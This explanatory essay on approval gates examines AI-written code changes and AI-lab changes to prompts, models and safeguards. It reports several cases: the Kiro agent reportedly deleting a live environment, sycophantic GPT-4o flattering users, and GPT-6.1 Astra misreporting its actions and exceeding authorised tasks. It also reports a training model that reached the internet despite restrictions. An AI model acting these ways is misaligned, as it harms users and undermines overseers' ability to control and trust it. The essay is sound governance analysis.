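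## Should changes written by AI face a stricter gate?

While Meta, Vercel and Intercom were removing human approvals, news reports in early 2026 described Amazon adding them, partly because of outages linked to AI tools. Amazon disputes much of the reporting. The incidents show that it is hard to decide which changes count as AI-written. In one, an agent reportedly acted directly on a live system, and in another a person followed an AI tool's bad advice.

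### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, a service that helps AWS customers track their spending reportedly went down for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the Financial Times' account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and Kiro chose to delete the environment and rebuild it. AWS treated such tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions, so the engineers didn't need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require.

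Amazon blames user error in configuring access controls and says any other tool or a manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the outage affected one service in one region and prompted no customer inquiries. The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving the assistant Amazon Q Developer. Amazon told the newspaper that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". It then publicly called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

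The two accounts of the December outage differ, but both describe an engineer with enough access to change a live system without a colleague's approval. Amazon points out that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts, but the request goes to the developer using it. An engineer who starts an agent and then authorises its actions is providing single approval.

AWS has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack notes that the company didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. The second omission matters because a stricter gate on AI-written pull requests wouldn't stop an agent that can change the live system without opening one.

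### The retail outages of March 2026

Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week. NDTV, summarising a Business Insider report on internal documents, gives figures for two outages that month. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, which led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. Amazon's AI tool Q was partly responsible. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after someone released a change without following the formal documentation and approval process.

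Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI", arguing that its systems let a user's error spread further than it should have, but this is hard to reconcile with its own description of the advice. According to the Financial Times, a briefing for a meeting about the outages originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, and somebody deleted the reference before the meeting.

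If Q contributed to the outage on 2 March and Amazon is right that AI was involved only once, then the outage that lost more than 50 times as many orders did not involve AI. The change that caused it bypassed the gate, so adding another approver would not have stopped it.

### What Amazon reportedly changed

The Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for Amazon's retail technology, had announced a new rule. According to the text reposted by SoylentNews, junior and mid-level engineers would need sign-off from someone more senior for any AI-assisted change. Amazon told Rogelberg (2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*) that these engineers do not need such sign-off, and said in its own statement that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false. Some commentary, including Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, still treats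 the rule as fact. The published accounts don't show whether the newspaper misread a proposal or Amazon dropped a plan.

Business Insider reported a different measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems whose failure can directly affect customers. According to NDTV, engineers working on these systems must have each change reviewed by two people, record it in an internal approval tool, and use an automated system that enforces Amazon's reliability rules. Treadwell described the measures as temporary and wrote that they would add "controlled friction".

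Under the reset, the approval gate depends on which system a change affects, and the rules also cover code that people write themselves. Each change requires three people, including the author. Amazon's denial is about rules for engineers who use AI, so it doesn't contradict this report.

### Do AI-written changes fail more often?

Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures. DORA's 2025 survey, *State of AI-assisted Software Development*, associated greater use of AI with faster but less stable delivery. The survey has the same weakness as DORA's work on outside approval, since respondents described both their habits and their results. It also compared respondents, not individual changes. A team's delivery might become less stable because its reviewers can't keep up, even if each AI-written change is as good as a human-written one.

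By Intercom's figures, however, engineers reverted AI-written backend changes about a tenth as often as human-written ones, though people may have kept the hardest work for themselves. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites some studies finding that AI-generated code adds technical debt, or that developers rewrite agents' code more often. It also cites a controlled experiment finding no evidence that code written with AI was harder for other developers to extend later.

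He and colleagues studied an unnamed, mid-sized business software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

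AI may not account for all of that increase. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months for colleagues whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that output rose to 1.46 times its earlier level. Developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The share of pull requests that merged stayed almost flat, and the share that were reverts fell slightly. The revert share doesn't distinguish between reverts of AI-written changes and reverts of other changes, so it is only a rough guide to how much more often engineers could have reverted AI-written ones. If they had reverted AI-written changes twice as often as others, the overall revert share would have risen by about 90% as AI went from writing almost no changes to writing 90% of them. Better models,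 new automated reviews or a habit of repairing faults without reverting could have hidden part of any increase.

That last possibility matters because bug fixes grew faster than other work. The researchers estimate that, at April 2026 usage levels, developers opened 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as before, and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code.

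To look for new faults, the researchers checked whether an author opened a bug fix in the same repository within seven days of merging a change. This happened 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-authored changes, but authors also opened new features 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general. The test is coarse because authors opened a fix within a week of merging about 45% of all changes, and many of those fixes must have been unrelated. The test would also miss a fault that a colleague repaired or that surfaced a month later.

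So the study provides, in its words, evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it can't rule out a moderate rise in failures. It has no data on incidents. Even a constant failure rate would mean more failures in total, since the company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 volume.

### What happened to the reviewers

The number of people reviewing code at the company grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. These shares and the growth in volume imply roughly nine times as many pull requests with no human review.

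Human reviewers also wrote comments on a smaller share of pull requests, down from about 39% to 21%. He and colleagues call an approval without a written comment *silent*. Silent approvals stayed at about half of all pull requests, so their number roughly tripled along with the number of pull requests. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but gave about twice as many silent approvals as before. Some silent approvals surely followed a careful reading of a correct change, but it seems unlikely that all the extra ones did.

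Reviewers were not more lenient with AI-written changes. The researchers compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that AI-written changes were about as likely as others to get a human review. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge.

Open-source projects may in practice apply a looser gate to AI-written changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations and found that someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found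 that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

Failure rates for AI-written and human-written changes are harder to compare when the two receive different amounts of review. If AI-written changes fail more often in projects where fewer people read them, the cause may be the lack of review. In that case, a stricter gate would help even if the code were no worse.

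### What a second approval costs when output doubles

Suppose a team merges 200 changes a month, each with one approval, and has 100 hours for reviewing. That allows 30 minutes per review. AI then doubles the output to 400 changes, but the review hours stay fixed. The time available for each review is:

minutes per review = (review hours × 60) / number of approvals

| Rule | Approvals needed per month | Minutes per review |
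|---|---|---|
| 200 changes, one approval each | 200 | 30 |
| 400 changes, one approval each | 400 | 15 |
| 400 changes, two approvals each | 800 | 7.5 |
| 400 changes, second approval if AI wrote the change (90%) | 760 | 7.9 |
| 400 changes, second approval for the riskiest 10% | 440 | 13.6 |
| The same, with no human approval for the safest 50% | 240 | 25 |

If the team still has 100 hours a month for review and a second approval is mandatory, each review gets a quarter of the time it got before AI. At 30 minutes per review, the team would need 400 hours a month. In 100 hours, it could approve only 100 changes, leaving the other 300 waiting. Under that pressure, engineers would probably approve more changes without comment, as happened at the company in the study.

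Two hurried reviews may catch less than one longer review. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reviewer misses 55% of faults in 15 minutes and 70% in 7.5 minutes. If the correlation between two reviewers' misses is 0.5, as in the earlier example, both hurried reviewers miss 0.7² + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 60%, so the second approval makes the gate slightly worse at catching mistakes. If their misses were independent, both would miss 49%, and the second approval would help a little. Either way, it would make it harder for an insider to release a harmful change.

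The rule reported at Amazon would concentrate the approval work further because only senior engineers could sign off. The team might have two senior engineers and eight junior and mid-level engineers, with those eight writing 320 of the 400 monthly changes. If AI helps with 90% of those 320, each senior would have to approve 144 a month, or about seven every working day. At 30 minutes each, those approvals would take 72 hours, nearly half of the working month.

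### Gate by who wrote the change

The best reason to treat AI-written changes differently is that the engineers who submit them may not understand them. An engineer who writes a change by hand has usually thought about every line, so after one colleague reviews it, two people understand it. If an agent writes the change and the engineer only skims it, the colleague may be the only person who has read it properly. An extra approval would bring the number back to two. GitHub follows similar reasoning when it does not count an engineer's approval of a change they asked Copilot to make.

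Agents may also act in ways that a person with the same access would not. In Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding*, Brent Ellis of the research company Forrester argues that human operators understand what they should and should not do, whereas an AI will use whatever resources it can reach to achieve its goal. The Kiro outage, as the Financial Times described it, fits that concern, but it is a better reason to restrict agents' permissions than to add reviewers for their code.

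The main objection is that AI-written changes are no longer a small, unusual group. When AI wrote a tenth of the code, requiring a second approval for AI-written changes would have added 10% to the number of reviews. When AI writes 90% of the code, the same rule adds 90%, which the table shows is almost the same as requiring two approvals for every change.

It is also hard to establish whether AI wrote a change. The company that He and colleagues studied had usage logs from its coding tools and a label for AI-authored pull requests, but these often conflicted. Of 113 developers who had never used AI according to the logs, 36 had written at least one pull request with the label. A rule about AI-written code would not have covered the engineer at Amazon who followed an AI tool's advice. A rule about AI-assisted changes would, but it would depend on engineers admitting they had consulted AI.

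A stricter gate gives engineers a reason not to label changes as written by AI, because the label brings an extra approval. Until now, some companies have encouraged engineers to show how much AI they use. But Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, reports that Amazon has revised its guidelines for engineers' roles to emphasise results for customers over the amount of AI used. If using AI also earns them no credit, some engineers will leave the label off.

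### Gate by risk, whoever the author is

A failure that stops customers from paying does them the same harm whether a person or an AI wrote the change. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research tells Tech Brew that "the bar for AI code is the human error rate", which implies that AI-written code needs no special gate if it meets that standard. Gating by risk also works without knowing who or what wrote the change. It leaves reviewers more time for each review, since a second approval for the riskiest tenth of changes reduces the average review in the table only from 15 minutes to 13.6. Amazon reportedly took this approach in its 90-day reset, choosing systems whose failure customers would notice.

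However, a risk score trained on code that people wrote may be wrong about AI-written changes. One feature in Meta's regression is the author's experience with the code. This experience is informative when the author wrote the change herself, but much less so when she asked an agent for it. AI also brings in authors who know the code less well. At the company that He and colleagues studied, managers increased their output by about 86% after adopting AI, more than any other group. In *On Autopilot?*, 67.5% of the pull requests that people wrote with AI came from contributors who did not own the code. A model trained on earlier incidents could underestimate the risk of such changes until it is updated with enough new incidents.

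This problem affects fixed rules less. A rule requiring two approvals for changes to a payment service doesn't need retraining, because the service is critical whether a person or an agent edits it. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* combines the two criteria by recommending senior review of AI-assisted changes that affect revenue, compliance or customers. But if those areas are important enough for senior review, it is not obvious why a junior engineer's handwritten changes to them should be exempt.

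### Gate by the tool's record

AI-written changes come from very different tools. One agent may have removed unused code for a year without trouble, while another started editing the payment service yesterday. A gate based on each tool's record can treat them differently, as Meta does when it requires 60 days without an incident before a runbook qualifies for RADAR. Such a gate also gives a tool's owners a reason to improve it and limits the damage when a faulty tool repeats a mistake across hundreds of changes.

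Harmful changes are rare, so a tool takes a long time to build a good record. If two in every thousand changes written by people are harmful, a tool would need about 1,500 changes without an incident before a team could be 95% confident that it was no worse. The team in the table, with 360 AI-written changes a month, would wait more than four months even if all of them came from one tool. A tool exactly as good as people would probably have an incident before then and fail the test.

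An AI tool may change before it has built up a long enough record of safe changes to be trusted. Between September 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic released three models that developers at the company in He and colleagues' study could have used. A new model, or a change to an agent's instructions or permissions, could make the agent better or worse. A strict team would restart the count each time and might never finish it. A record is also weak evidence about new kinds of work, since 1,500 successful edits to documentation don't show that a tool can safely change a payment timeout.

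A few serious incidents in an AI tool's first hundred changes are enough to justify a stricter gate, but a hundred clean changes are little evidence that a looser gate would be safe. A team could therefore set the number of approvals based on risk and use the tool's record mainly to tighten the gate.

Authorship would then help determine whose approval counts. Suppose a payment service requires two people to understand each change. If an engineer writes a ten-second timeout on bank requests herself and a colleague reviews it, two people have considered what happens when a bank stalls. If she asks an agent to write it and doesn't read the code, two colleagues need to review it.

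## Which changes at AI laboratories need more than one person's approval?

An AI laboratory can change what its chatbot tells millions of people without editing any code, by adding a sentence to the system prompt, switching to a new model version, or loosening the filter that blocks dangerous requests. AWS puts new models and altered guardrails in its top risk tier. A second approver helps only if that person can find out what the change will do, and reading the change often isn't enough to find out.

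### What a reviewer can tell by reading

| Change | What reading shows | What only testing shows |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in a system prompt | What the sentence asks for, and whether company policy allows it | How it alters answers, including answers on other subjects |
| A new model version | Whether the name matches the version the company tested | Almost everything about how the model behaves |
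| A loosened safeguard | That it is looser, and the reason given | How many more dangerous requests get through |

Prompts are written in ordinary language, so a reviewer needs no technical training to see that a sentence is political or insulting. Side effects are harder to foresee. For example, the line that Anthropic added to make Claude less wordy looked harmless but lowered the model's score on one evaluation.

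Switching to a new model may only require changing one name in a settings file, but the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like code. The approver therefore has to judge test results, and she adds little unless she can ask for other tests or refuse approval.

A change that loosens a safeguard can be as small as the ten-second timeout change. Suppose a filter scores each request for danger from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. An engineer raises the limit to 0.7 because the filter keeps blocking chemistry homework. Suppose also that the service gets 10 million requests a day, 1,000 of them dangerous. The old limit lets through 2% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. The new limit lets through 10% and wrongly blocks 0.1%, so each day the filter blocks about 40,000 fewer harmless requests and lets through 80 more dangerous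 ones.

A reviewer can't see either number in the edited line. Even with both numbers, somebody has to decide whether the trade-off is acceptable, so the change needs an approver who can answer for the risk as well as one who can check the work. A laboratory could also require two people to loosen a filter but let one person tighten it in an emergency. An overly strict filter also does harm, but the laboratory can usually undo that harm by restoring the old limit.

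### Grok's unapproved prompts

In February 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, briefly censored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval.

Somebody changed Grok's prompt again at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. xAI said that the change was meant to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic, and that it broke company policy. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes how Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about a baseball player's salary or the name of a streaming service. Neowin reports that, according to xAI, the person who made the change had circumvented the company's existing code review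 process for prompt changes.

Almost any colleague who read that instruction could have recognised the problem, so xAI needed software to block the release of any prompt that a second person hadn't approved, rather than a more expert reviewer. xAI had a review rule but not dual control, because one person could still change the live prompt alone.

heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that xAI didn't explain how an unauthorised person had such extensive access, or why the change went unnoticed at first. The employee may have used an administrator's override, edited the live setting directly or found some other way around the review. Each would need a different repair, and outsiders can't tell whether xAI made the right one.

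The instruction may also have had an effect that a reviewer would not have predicted. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that the altered prompt told Grok to distrust "mainstream narratives" and that Grok applied this to the Holocaust too. This relies on Grok's description of its prompt, which xAI had not confirmed.

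xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without a review, and have a team watch for bad answers around the clock. It published prompts within days. In July, however, Grok produced antisemitic posts, and xAI partly blamed a line in the prompt that told it not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. The software developer Simon Willison found that this line was missing from the published history. He noted that xAI was updating the repository by hand and urged it to publish each new prompt automatically. About a year after xAI created the repository, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a third-party listing, still included it, but the listing doesn't show whether the prompts are complete or current.

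The other two promises are harder to check from outside, because a published prompt doesn't show who approved it. Publication also isn't an approval gate, since the public sees a prompt only after xAI has written it and perhaps already put it into use. A company can also change a chatbot without changing its prompt. The Decoder cites tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects further training or some other control. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when somebody asked xAI to disclose such controls as well.

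### OpenAI's sycophancy update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had followed its release process. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery.

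Before a release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. It also ran safety evaluations that could block a launch, but these mostly concerned harm by malicious users. It used tests for deception and false statements mainly to track progress. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. In an *A/B test*, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like the update.

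Experienced staff also talked to the model. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. These impressions conflicted with the favourable numbers, and OpenAI launched the update because the trial users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The A/B test results were weaker evidence than they appeared, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and also used such ratings among its test measures. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would tend to score well on them. The test could therefore miss the same flaw as the training, much as two reviewers with the same background might miss the same problem. The staff who talked to the model were a more independent check, but they could only advise.

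By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the model's flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say who approved the emergency prompt change.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve each new model's behaviour before launch. Deception, false statements, unreliability or personality problems could now block a release, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence was a tester's impression. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It didn't say who would approve a model, or whether a tester could withhold approval.

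Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* argues that OpenAI released the update prematurely. OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, that they should not be sycophantic. Like xAI, OpenAI had a written rule but nothing in its release process that enforced it.

### Who must sign off a new model

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy for models that might cause severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The policies differ in who decides and who only advises.

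| Laboratory | Who decides | Who advises or learns of the decision | Who else can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal experts and outside reviewers advise, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision | The board and the Trust, in one special case |
| OpenAI | The company's leadership | The Safety Advisory Group advises | A board committee can delay it |
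| Google DeepMind | The Launch Review forum | Internal and external experts, as needed | Not stated |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, comes closest to dual control. Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts write a report on the risks of its models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the report is adequate and what it means for releases. The policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree, or whether the officer reports to the chief executive. If so, the officer may find it difficult to refuse.

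The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, normally hear about the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only if a *marginal risk* argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that AI is creating a high level of risk across the industry but Anthropic's models add relatively little to it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of an earlier version, says the requirement applies when a decision is partly based on marginal risk. "A major role" is a narrower condition, and the people who want to proceed may be the ones who judge whether their argument meets it.

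Outside reviewers can publish their disagreement with an Anthropic report, but they can't block a release. The policy gives them 30 days to comment, and their review may finish after the board and the Trust have seen the report. The chief executive and the officer need the board's approval to change the policy, so they can't remove the gate on their own.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group can recommend against a release but can't block it, because the company's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations. A board committee oversees leadership's decisions, and OpenAI (2025) told governments in February of that year that the committee could delay a release until it had resolved any safety concerns. This is weaker than requiring the committee's signature, because a release goes ahead if the committee does nothing. This version of the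 framework dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it was still the foundation of the company's approach.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), once a model reaches certain levels of dangerous capability, the company may release it only after "the appropriate governance function" has accepted the remaining risk. The framework does not name this body, but Google (2026) says that the Launch Review forum approves model releases. This implies that the forum can refuse a release, but does not show how many of its members must agree. A commentary on the framework, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls its governance section thin and criticises its reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

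Many of the changes in this section might never reach these people. The policies concern severe or catastrophic harm, so they probably wouldn't cover an instruction to talk about South African politics. Google DeepMind reassesses a later version of a model only if it has meaningful new capabilities, or performs materially better, in a way that could undermine the case for its safety. An update like OpenAI's in 2025, which made a model more flattering but no more capable, might not trigger a reassessment.

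### The release that OpenAI stopped

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes failed to disclose its actions accurately, and it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model tried to use outside tools even when this could be unsafe.

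An agent that continues without asking gives nobody a chance to approve its next step. If it also misreports what it has done, a person who relies on its summary may approve a different change from the one described.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less prone to "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard, but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making a model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions.

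The decision fits the promise OpenAI made after the sycophancy update, which it released in 2025 because it gave good results more weight than doubts about the model's behaviour. In 2026, OpenAI gave up a planned launch just before its annual developer conference because of concerns about deception, despite progress in other areas.

It is less clear why the gate stopped the release, because none of these reports identifies who made the decision, whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it or whether anybody wanted to go ahead. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites the New York Times for the same basic reason, that the model fell short of safety standards. OpenAI hasn't published the test results or the standard, so outsiders can't judge how far short the model fell or whether a slightly better one would have passed.

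OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. On 20 September, another of its models, which was supposed to have no internet access during training, found a way to reach a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. By the time it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI therefore had strong reasons to refuse a doubtful release, and the same gate might be less likely to stop one in a calmer month with a competitor about to launch.

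### Where laboratories publish a two-person rule

Most published commitments to two-person control protect *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) lists "multi-party approval" among its controls on access to the weights of unreleased models. Google DeepMind recommends stronger security for models that have substantially accelerated AI development, and says this may include measures to prevent one person from gaining access alone. Google's company-wide controls, described earlier, also require more than one identity for code that runs in production.

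Anthropic (2026) still publishes the security plans it announced in October 2024, which include "multi-party authorization and mandatory code review on production code". The stated purpose of these measures, though, is to end standing access to model weights. Anthropic called the plans non-binding, and they don't specify how many people must review a change. In May 2025 it narrowed the threats that this level of security has to withstand by excluding sophisticated insiders, against whom a second approver is most useful.

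Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go further. The company says that once AI can replace a laboratory's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, the laboratory should have controls that would stop even its chief executive from bypassing the rules on internal use of models. Anthropic also says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

None of these commitments specifies how many people must approve loosening a safeguard. Anthropic's policy lets the company either keep its safeguards as its latest risk report describes them, or record noteworthy changes and report them, generally in the next report. Readers might learn of a looser filter up to six months later. Google DeepMind sends material changes in a model's *safety case*, the written argument that a model is safe enough to use, to its governance body for review. That could include a major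 change to a filter, but somebody first has to decide that the change is material.

xAI has promised that no employee can change a prompt without a review, which implies at least two people. Anthropic's Claude Code team says it requires one human approval for system prompt changes. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies described here set no such rule for prompts, although either company may have an internal one.

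OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to summarise how it meets the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to the framework, under the code, developers of the most powerful models need a documented process for assessing severe risks and deciding whether they are acceptable, adequate protection against theft and tampering, and a report on each model that they update when the case for the model's safety weakens. OpenAI has made the board of its Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing these risks in the EU.

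OpenAI's summary of the code mentions no requirement that two people approve a release, a prompt or a safeguard. It gives multi-party approval as an example of how the company controls access to weights, which doesn't show that the code requires it. A laboratory that followed OpenAI's description could have a board overseeing its severe risks and still let one engineer change its chatbot's prompt without a second person's approval.
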